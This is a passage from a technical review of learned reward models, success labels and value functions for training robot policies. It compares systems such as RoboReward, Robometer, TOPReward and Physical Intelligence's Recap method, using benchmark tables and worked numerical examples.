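Fine-tuning moved the 8-billion-parameter model from seventh place to first. The commercial models date from 2025, so their successors may well rank differently. Errors also varied widely between datasets. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40 on one dataset and 1.49 on another, and RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. A team therefore can't tell from a ranking by average error which model will suit its own robot.

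RoboReward also has an advantage on this benchmark, because most of the benchmark's failures come from the same procedure as those in its training data. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without the artificial failures, its overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena, where the failures are real, hardly changed (0.81 with them and 0.80 without). They read this as evidence that RoboArena covers too few robots to teach a general model. That may be right, but the result could equally mean that artificial failures mainly help a model recognise other artificial failures.

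### From benchmark scores to policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether accurate rewards lead to good policies by saving their simulated reward model at several stages of its training and running online reinforcement learning with each version. The correlation between a version's accuracy and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83. Because these were versions of one model at different levels of quality, the result doesn't show that accuracy can predict which of two decent models will produce the better policy when they make different kinds of mistakes.

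They then trained policies on a real robot arm, again online. Each run started from a policy trained on demonstrations and lasted 6,000 steps. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person marking success | 75% | 90% |

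The order matches the benchmark, though with two models and two tasks that could easily be chance. The person's reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, beat both models' five-level scores. In this experiment, a reliable sparse reward worked better than a finer but less reliable one.

None of these policies learned offline. RoboReward would be easy to use offline because it needs only a video and a sentence. But it gives only one score, at the end of each recording, so the learner still has to rely on the long chain of value estimates that dense rewards are supposed to shorten.

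### Three other designs

Other general reward models from 2026 score a video as it goes along.

| System | Input | Output | Training data for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Whole video and instruction | One score from 1 to 5 | 45,072 scored examples |
| Robometer | Video so far and instruction, optionally a second video | Progress and success for each frame, and the better of two videos | About 1.06 million recordings, including failures |
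| TOPReward | Video so far and instruction | Log-probability of the answer "True" | None |
| Large Reward Models | One or two frames and instruction, optionally the first frame | Three separate models, for comparison, progress and completion | Frames from 24 sources, labelled by time |

**Robometer** starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. For a successful demonstration, the target for progress is the fraction of the video that has passed. For a failed attempt, the model only has to learn that the failure is worse than a success at the same task, so nobody has to decide how much progress the attempt made. The model also learns from pairs in which one video shows the wrong task, and from videos played partly backwards, as in ReWiND.

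Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on recordings from three universities, some with robots absent from its training data. They scored each model's ranking of attempts by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. If there were no ties, Robometer put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 75% for RoboReward 4B. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer scored 0.55, so more than half of its lead over RoboReward 4B came from its larger dataset.

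The Robometer paper's most relevant experiment for offline learning used a mixture of expert and clumsy attempts at two tasks, recorded on a robot arm absent from Robometer's training data. The researchers labelled the attempts automatically and trained policies offline with IQL. On average, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. RoboReward did about as well as a sparse reward. Since every run used IQL, most of the difference should come from the labels. Robometer's rewards worked best with the lowest discount factor tried, 0.9, which fits the argument that dense rewards help by letting a learner look less far ahead. For each reward, though, the paper reports the best checkpoint from several discount factors, and a team that couldn't test its policies would have had to guess which to use.

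**TOPReward** involves no reward training. A VLM receives the video so far, a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and a question about whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the VLM gives to the word "True". This avoids having to get sensible percentages out of a language model. Chen and colleagues also tried using the probability of the instruction, but that worked less well. They suspect that a visible apple makes the word "apple" in the instruction likely even when nobody has peeled it.

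In Chen and colleagues' tests, TOPReward had a value-order correlation of 0.87 with Qwen3-VL-8B, on recordings where GVL scored 0.22 with the same VLM and Robometer scored 0.84. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Robometer scored 0.94 and TOPReward 0.40. The test videos differ, and the prompts may too. Chen and colleagues found that adding the formatting normally used for chatting with a VLM can make TOPReward much worse. The two teams also use slightly different correlations, but this doesn't explain the conflicting results, because Chen and colleagues report both kinds and TOPReward does well on each. Each team's method came first in its own tests, so a prospective user would do best to try both.

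For policy training, TOPReward's scores became weights for behaviour cloning. The weight of a recorded step is

weight = exp(0.2 × change in log-probability), but at most 2

A step that raises the log-probability from −5 to −2 gets a weight of exp(0.6) = 1.82, and a step that lowers it by the same amount gets 0.55. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks on a real arm and trained the policies offline. Weighted cloning scored 40.7 out of 60, counting partial successes, compared with 28.7 for ordinary cloning. It did better on every task, but each task had only ten trials.

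*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B separately. One picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and one classifies whether the task is complete. The paper takes eleven evenly spaced frames from each training video and labels them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.

Fine-tuning reduced the average error in predicted progress from 0.38 to 0.30. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels, as the training frames are, this is still worse than always answering 0.5, which would give a lower error of 0.27. Fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of completion predictions, which rose from 69.2% to 69.4%.

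The progress model nevertheless improved real policies. Wu and colleagues recorded and scored 60 attempts by an existing policy on each of four tasks. They then trained offline by behaviour cloning, repeating the best attempts, cutting others off soon after their highest score and discarding the worst. The table shows the number of successes in 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Scores from the general VLM | Scores from the progress model |
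|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Using the general VLM's scores made results considerably worse on two of the four tasks, which a team would have discovered only by running the new policy. Using the progress model's scores improved results on all four. Wu and colleagues averaged the three highest scores in each recording, which reduces the effect of isolated errors. Choosing between whole recordings is also easier than rewarding single steps.

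### Is elapsed time the same as progress?

Robometer and the progress model both treat elapsed time in a successful video as progress, but people work at different speeds, as SARM notes. Mistakes are a more serious problem, because a robot can drop an object, pick it up again and still succeed.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that shows how often this happens. It has 3,156 recordings of one type of robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Every recording ends in success, but 263 (8%) contain a mistake. Most of the recordings are expert demonstrations, but in 244 a trained policy was in control and a person stepped in when necessary. Of those 244, 179 (73%) contain a mistake. Time is therefore a fair guide to progress in clean demonstrations but a poor one in recordings of trained policies,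 which make up much of the data that offline reinforcement learning is meant to use.

Tests based on time have the same weakness. Suppose the true progress in four frames is 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 1, because the robot drops a bottle after the second frame. A model that predicts all four values correctly has a rank correlation of 0.8 with time, while a model that misses the drop and predicts 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 has a correlation of 1.

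In Liang and colleagues' experiments, three versions of Robometer looked equally good when judged only by how closely their predictions followed time, but they differed widely in how well they ranked failed, partial and successful attempts. The version trained only to predict progress had a value-order correlation, which measures this agreement with time, of 0.93 in unfamiliar scenes, nearly the same as the full model's 0.94. But its τ for ranking the attempts was 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos raised τ to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

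Wang and colleagues' own model, REMORA, is trained on progress labels that fall when the robot makes a mistake. It keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. An image of a bottle in its bin might mean that the robot hasn't started or that it has just dropped the bottle, so the probabilities can have two peaks. Averaging them would give a value that fits neither case, so REMORA takes the peak nearest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 using the median of the same probabilities and 0.035 for SARM trained on the same labels. SARM was slightly better at putting the frames in order.

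The labels still depend on time, though. During a mistake, the target falls no faster than it was rising before. If it was rising by 0.01 per frame, a 5-frame mistake lowers it by at most 0.05 and a 20-frame mistake by at most 0.2, even if the shorter mistake sent the bottle back to the start. Annotators also had to mark every stage and every mistake by hand. The benchmark covers two tasks, and Wang and colleagues compared REMORA only with SARM and variants of REMORA. They didn't train a policy on any of the estimates, online or offline.

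### Accurate estimates and useful rewards

Zhang and colleagues warn in their July 2026 survey that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress estimator can still be unsuitable for training a robot as it acts. They describe the scores of untrained VLMs as a rough prior that often needs rescaling, thresholds or careful prompts before it can serve as a reward.

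In simulated experiments, Wu and colleagues took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and continued training it online with rewards from different models.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
| Their three models added together | 55.3% |
| The simulator's true reward | 60.7% |

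TOPReward had a high value-order correlation in Chen and colleagues' tests, but training with it made the policy worse. The progress model gave the best result, although its average error was no lower than that of a constant guess. This is probably partly because online training depends on properties of the scores that tests of frame order don't check. For instance, TOPReward's log-probability has no fixed scale, and a score can rise steadily through successful videos but still be too high for failures.

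The differences are small, however. Even the true reward added only five points, and Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, so another training run could reorder the middle of the table. The policies were also trained online. An offline learner uses only recorded frames, so it never visits new situations in which a reward model might go wrong. A model that fails in these online tests could therefore still be good enough to label recorded data.

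### False positives

Scoring a failure as a success is usually the most harmful error a reward model can make. Liang and colleagues saw this when they used RoboReward to train a real robot online. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, so the system ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. Training raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. On a two-stage task, the success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer.

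Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, tested Robometer on about 10,000 simulated attempts with known outcomes in each of four groups of tasks. In the group that varies the goal, only 27.5% of the attempts that Robometer accepted as successes were real successes, compared with 61.1% for Qwen3-VL without any robot training. Both models also missed most of the real successes. Robometer made these errors even though its training data had included demonstrations of the same tasks.

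The share of positive labels that are wrong also depends on what proportion of the archive's recordings are successes. For example, a model might recognise 90% of successes and wrongly accept 10% of failures. If half of 1,000 recordings are successes, it accepts 450 successes and 50 failures, so 10% of its positive labels are wrong. If only 100 are successes, it accepts 90 successes and 90 failures, so half of its positive labels are wrong. Automatic labels would save the most work in archives full of failed attempts, but a given error rate also does the most harm there.

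The same experiments show that bad rewards can make a policy worse. The policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. They practised inside a learned video model that predicts what the camera would show after each action. This is close to offline learning because training involves no new attempts in the real environment, but the policy can still find actions whose predicted videos the reward model wrongly rewards. The starting policy succeeded 43.4% of the time. Training with a success classifier built from one demonstration per task lowered this to 31.7%, while using Qwen3-VL as the reward model raised it to 49.4% and using Robometer raised it to 50.6%.

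A simple check raised success a little further, to 52.3%. Whenever Qwen3-VL accepted an imagined attempt, the system regenerated the video from the same actions with different random noise, and dropped the attempt if Qwen3-VL rejected the new video. The check catches errors by the video model rather than the judge, so it has no direct equivalent for real recordings.

A policy trained on a fixed dataset can't try new behaviors that exploit errors in the reward model, but it can still learn the wrong behavior if the model scores failures in the dataset as successes, as with the delusions in DeepMind's sketched rewards.

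### The work that people still do

None of these systems needs a reward formula or instruments to track objects, but they all need other kinds of human work, much of it from people who know robots well.

| Experiment | Policy training | Human work that remained |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, real arm | Online | Scoring rules, RoboArena scores, label checks for the benchmark, demonstrations for the starting policy |
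| Robometer, real arm | Online | Setting the point where the task ends in each training source, resetting the scene |
| Robometer with IQL | Offline | The same end points, recording expert and clumsy attempts, tuning the discount factor |
| TOPReward, weighted cloning | Offline | 50 demonstrations per task, choosing the prompt |
| Large Reward Models, simulation | Online | Demonstrations for the starting policy, tuning how often to query the model |
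| Large Reward Models, weighted cloning | Offline | Demonstrations for the starting policy, 60 recorded attempts per task |
| Qwen3-VL as judge in a video model | In imagined video | One demonstration per simulated task |

Choosing Robometer's end points took only about two minutes per data source, because Liang and colleagues looked at just ten recordings from each. In a few sources, the operators stopped recording at such different times that no single end point suited all the videos, so the team used those videos only for comparisons.

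A team that wants reliable scores for its own robot may also have to collect failures. Liang and colleagues tried Robometer on a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, and its τ for ranking attempts was 0.44. Fine-tuning it on that collection, which has about 11,000 recordings with known outcomes, raised τ to 0.80. Fine-tuning the original Qwen3-VL on the same recordings gave a τ of only 0.10, so the general training clearly helped, as did the local examples.

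## Success labels and learned values in place of dense rewards

In the example with states S, T and B, a single reward at the goal was enough, because the recursion for Q-values computed the value of every earlier step. Some researchers argue that this approach can also work on real robots, so nobody has to write a dense reward or train a model to produce one. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a value function is trained on those labels. The change in value from one moment to the next then provides the step-by-step feedback.

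The best-known case is π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method called Recap to train it to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes.

### From one label to a value for every moment

Recap uses the same reward for every task:

r = −1 for each step before the end

r = 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and −C at the end of a failed one

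C is a large constant, and there is no discounting, so the return at any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

The value function is a neural network that predicts this return from the camera images and the instruction. Its training target for each recorded frame is the actual return from that frame to the end of the episode. Amin and colleagues divide the returns by the length of the task's longest episode, which puts them between −1 and 0, and the network predicts a probability for each of 201 levels in that range.

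Q-learning would instead build its targets from its own estimates. Recap never uses the value of an unrecorded action, and it doesn't pass value back through thousands of estimates, a process in which Park and colleagues found that errors grow. However, its values describe how the recorded attempts turned out on average, not what the best combination of recorded actions could achieve. Amin and colleagues accept that a Q-function would be better in principle, but found their approach simple and highly reliable.

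### One advantage in numbers

The advantage measures whether the robot did better or worse than expected over the next 50 steps, which take one second:

A = sum of the next 50 rewards + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts another minute of work, so V(now) = −3,000. The 50 rewards add up to −50.

| What happens in the next second | V afterwards | Advantage |
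|---|---|---|
| Work proceeds at the expected pace | −2,950 | −50 − 2,950 + 3,000 = 0 |
| A quick, clean grasp saves a second | −2,900 | −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50 |
| The gripper takes hold at a bad angle | −3,400 | −50 − 3,400 + 3,000 = −450 |

Physical Intelligence's web page *π∗0.6* (2025), which accompanies the paper, gives the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at the wrong angle and may later struggle to insert it into the machine. If the value function has learned that such grasps lead to trouble, the value drops at the grasp, so training attributes the difficulty to the grasp rather than the insertion.

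This is potential-based shaping with the learned value as the potential. Popov and colleagues wrote their potential-like stages for brick stacking by hand, while Recap estimates its potential from outcomes. The signal is small. If the longest espresso attempt lasts 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps, saving one second changes the scaled value by 0.005, the distance between two adjacent levels of the 201.

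### Asking the policy for good actions

Recap labels each advantage positive or negative by comparing it with a threshold. In later rounds of training, the threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts count as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, only about 10% do. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot is operating, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

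For example, suppose that 30% of recorded grasps are good and 70% are bad, and that 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones have positive labels. Among the positive examples, the share of good grasps is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77

Plain imitation would grasp well 30% of the time, and the policy with the positive label would do so 77% of the time, even though some of the labels are wrong. Training also omits the label 30% of the time, so the network learns the unlabelled mixture of good and bad grasps as well. This lets a designer exaggerate the difference between the labelled and unlabelled policies. Squaring the ratio of labelled to unlabelled probabilities raises the rate of good grasps to 96%. Amin and colleagues use this sparingly, because strong settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

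They compared this step with two alternatives on the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression, which resembles the last step of IQL, reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. PPO, a popular online algorithm, also fell far short of Recap.

### What took new robot runs

The first stage of Recap is offline. The value function and the policy train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and the policy then imitates demonstrations of the target task. This gave better policies than ordinary imitation throughout. The robots then attempted each task, and people sometimes took over to correct them.

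| Task | Time limit | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None |
| Eleven kinds of laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |

(For the boxes, the paper's appendix describes the 600 attempts as demonstrations.)

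Most of the reported gain came from these new runs. The final policy completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the offline-stage policy on espresso and on the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, and failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without corrections increased the number folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly slowed after the first round, then reached twice its original rate after the second.

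As in DeepMind's reward sketching, each round of training is offline, but the whole procedure depends on live runs. The comparison also lacks a control policy that only imitates the successful attempts and the corrections, so there is no way to tell how much the learned values contributed beyond the new data.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this result came from reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts by the robot alone and 658 with corrections.

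Ai, Amin and colleagues introduced a successor, *π0.7*, in April 2026. They trained one general model on mixed recordings, including failures, and described each recording in the model's input. The description can include the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. According to Physical Intelligence, the model learned partly from data generated during Recap training and matched the success rates of the separate Recap policies, sometimes at higher speed. Recap had helped to produce good recordings, but people supplied the quality scores and marked the mistakes.

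### Goals that come with their own labels

For some tasks, people don't even have to label successes by hand. Hindsight relabelling treats a state that a recording reached as if it had been the goal. The recording from S through B to the dead end fails to reach the original goal, but it shows how to get from S to B. A program can label that part with −1 for each step and 0 on arrival at B. The policy takes the goal as an extra input, so it can learn from many goals at once. A recording of 1,000 steps contains 500,500 pairs of a step and a later state.

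A goal state can replace a dense reward only when a state can express the aim. An image of a neatly folded shirt can serve as a goal, but "make coffee without spilling any" also restricts what happens before the coffee is made. If results depend partly on luck, a reckless action that happened to work also counts as a success.

Labels that need no manual work don't shorten the task either. In *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used hindsight relabelling for every method they tested on 13 OGBench datasets. IQL with sparse rewards succeeded 20% of the time on average, and never in the largest ant maze. When the researchers added small random errors to the values along expert routes through that maze, many states had lower values than the states before them, despite being closer to the goal.

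### A dense signal from predicted futures

Occupancy reward shaping (ORS) generates a dense reward from the recordings. It first trains a model of where the recorded behaviour tends to lead after a given action, weighting the near future more heavily. The training uses a recursion much like the one for Q-values, in which the futures of an action are a mixture of the next state, with weight 1 − γ, and the futures of that next state, with weight γ. Recordings that pass through the same state therefore share their futures.

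The reward for an action is minus the average squared distance between its predicted future states and the goal. Suppose the goal is at position 10. One action leads to positions 6 and 8 with equal probability, and another to 3 and 11. Both average 7, but

reward for the first = −(4² + 2²) / 2 = −10

reward for the second = −(7² + 1²) / 2 = −25

The more dependable action gets the higher reward. In practice, ORS estimates the distance from the generative model's internal errors instead of drawing samples like this. It then trains a second network to predict the result, and IQL uses that network's output as its reward. Venugopal and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same, but only under assumptions about the environment and data coverage that shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) doesn't need.

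The table gives success rates as percentages. Go-Fresh also derives a dense reward, using shortest paths through a graph of recorded states. HIQL keeps the sparse reward and uses one policy to set intermediate goals for another.

| Dataset | IQL, sparse reward | HIQL | Go-Fresh | ORS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a giant maze | 0 | 72 | 30 | 56 |
| Three cubes | 7 | 3 | 18 | 37 |
| Three cubes, noisy data | 2 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
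| Scene with several objects | 51 | 38 | 56 | 80 |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 4 | 26 | 7 | 74 | 70 |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 6 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Average of all 13 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 44 |

Density alone doesn't explain the improvement. A reward based on the distance from the current state to the goal is just as dense, but with it IQL succeeded only 3% of the time in both the giant maze and the three-cube task. On the three-cube task, that is worse than with the sparse reward. Predicted futures include information about walls and obstacles that the current distance to the goal leaves out.

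ORS still needs tuning, particularly of IQL's parameter τ, which sets how much weight the value estimates give to the best recorded actions. The maze needed a τ of 0.6, which gave 56% success, compared with 1% at 0.9. The task with three cubes needed the higher setting, with success rising from 4% at 0.6 to 37% at 0.9. With records from the DIII-D fusion reactor in San Diego, ORS had the best average score on two of three tasks that involve steering the plasma towards target conditions, though one of those leads was far smaller than the margin of error.

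### Contrasting successes with spoiled copies

Qiu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, avoid estimating values altogether, and with them the overestimates that thin data cause. Their method, PREFORL, trains the policy to prefer successful behaviour to failures, some of them synthetic. PaperNotes' *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, an online summary of the paper, describes the steps:

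1. Split the recordings into successes and failures by their return.
2. Sample steps from a successful recording, keeping them in order.
3. Make one spoiled copy by adding random noise to the actions.
4. Make another by finding the most similar state in a failed recording and substituting the action taken there.
5. Train the policy to make the original actions more likely than the spoiled ones, using the same kind of loss as PLARE.

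Training on the noisy copies has the same effect as pessimism, because the policy learns to avoid actions just outside the data. The substituted actions provide examples of failure in similar situations.

The scores below are from PaperNotes. CPL is the contrastive method that PLARE is based on, and ReBRAC is a conventional offline method that estimates values. The first three rows are normalised scores for a simulated hand, and the last two are success rates.

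| Dataset | ReBRAC | CPL | PREFORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twirl a pen, human data | 104 | 100 | 119 |
| Open a door, cloned data | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Hammer a nail, cloned data | 7 | 13 | 28 |
| Walker, medium | 42 | 85 | 98 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 0 | 47 | 100 |

The door and hammer scores are still low. For the running tasks, the researchers made success labels by thresholding the dense reward at the 75th percentile, so the labels depended on a hand-written formula. On the half-cheetah data, where half the recordings come from an expert, simply imitating the labelled successes might also do well.

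Like PLARE, the method can't stitch together parts of different attempts. It also assumes that a slightly altered action is worse, which is wrong when several ways to move are equally good. And it needs at least one successful recording to copy.

### When the value function is wrong

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a failed attempt to use Recap's learned values for robotic chess. A large value function memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then trained a smaller network for less time, but policies that used its advantages succeeded only 29% to 32% of the time, compared with 32% for plain behaviour cloning and 34% for cloning only the successes.

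Memorisation is especially damaging to Recap. Within any single recording, the target rises by exactly 1 per step, even while the robot is dropping something. A network that has memorised the recording reproduces that rise, so the advantage is −50 + 50 = 0 for every action. The value function has to compare similar moments across recordings to learn that a drop delays the task.

Proponents answer that better value functions can fix this. Amin and colleagues mix web images and text into training to reduce memorisation. *SimPT* (2026) changed how Recap produces its advantage labels and raised success from 76.5% to 79.4%, with 1,400 simulated trials for each version. The choice of network can matter more than such a change to the labels. In *ViVa* (2026), the same recipe succeeded 63% of the time on three real tasks when the value function came from a VLM, and 80% when it came from a video generator.

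More data from a good policy may not improve the learned values where they are least accurate, because such a policy rarely encounters serious failures. *RePO-VLA* (2026) therefore deliberately creates slips and misplaced objects and records people correcting them. This adds human work and is possible only where failures are safe.

Long tasks are a separate problem. Recap avoids long chains of estimates, and ORS makes errors in such chains less harmful. But Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that even ORS gives little guidance on tasks such as a large combination lock, where very few sequences succeed and almost every recorded future is far from the goal. *ValueFormer* (2026) replaces Recap's count of remaining steps with values based on the stage of the task, so the designer again has to do some of the work.

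### Who decides what counts as success

For Recap, people rated the attempts on several measures of quality, and the researchers combined the ratings into one label. Rating attempts takes far less effort than drawing a reward curve, but running them takes time. If every box attempt had run to its time limit, the two rounds would have taken 320 robot hours. Amin and colleagues say the method still needs human work, including labelling, corrections and resetting the scene.

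The penalty for failure is also a design choice. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), another team's version of Recap, sets it equal to the length of the longest episode. If that is 10,000 steps, a shortcut that saves 1,000 steps leaves the expected return unchanged when it adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate. That tradeoff may be acceptable for folding shirts, but hardly for carrying hot coffee past people. A penalty per step would make no sense in medicine, since a shorter stay can mean that the patient died.

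A VLM could take over the judging, though the false positives of robot reward models show the risk.

### Where success labels have been enough

Success labels have worked for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. In these tasks, a policy trained on demonstrations already succeeded in some attempts, and the robots could practise safely. Success labels have also worked in simulated mazes and some object-handling tasks, where a program can check whether the robot reached the goal. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm learned to stack bricks from a sparse reward when its attempts started from points along a trained controller's path.

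The evidence is weaker when all the data were collected beforehand. ORS succeeded 37% of the time with three cubes and 20% on the larger button puzzles. Recap's offline stage improved on imitation, but its recordings were human demonstrations, and the large gains required new attempts. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a method for precise tasks that learns online from a few hours of data.
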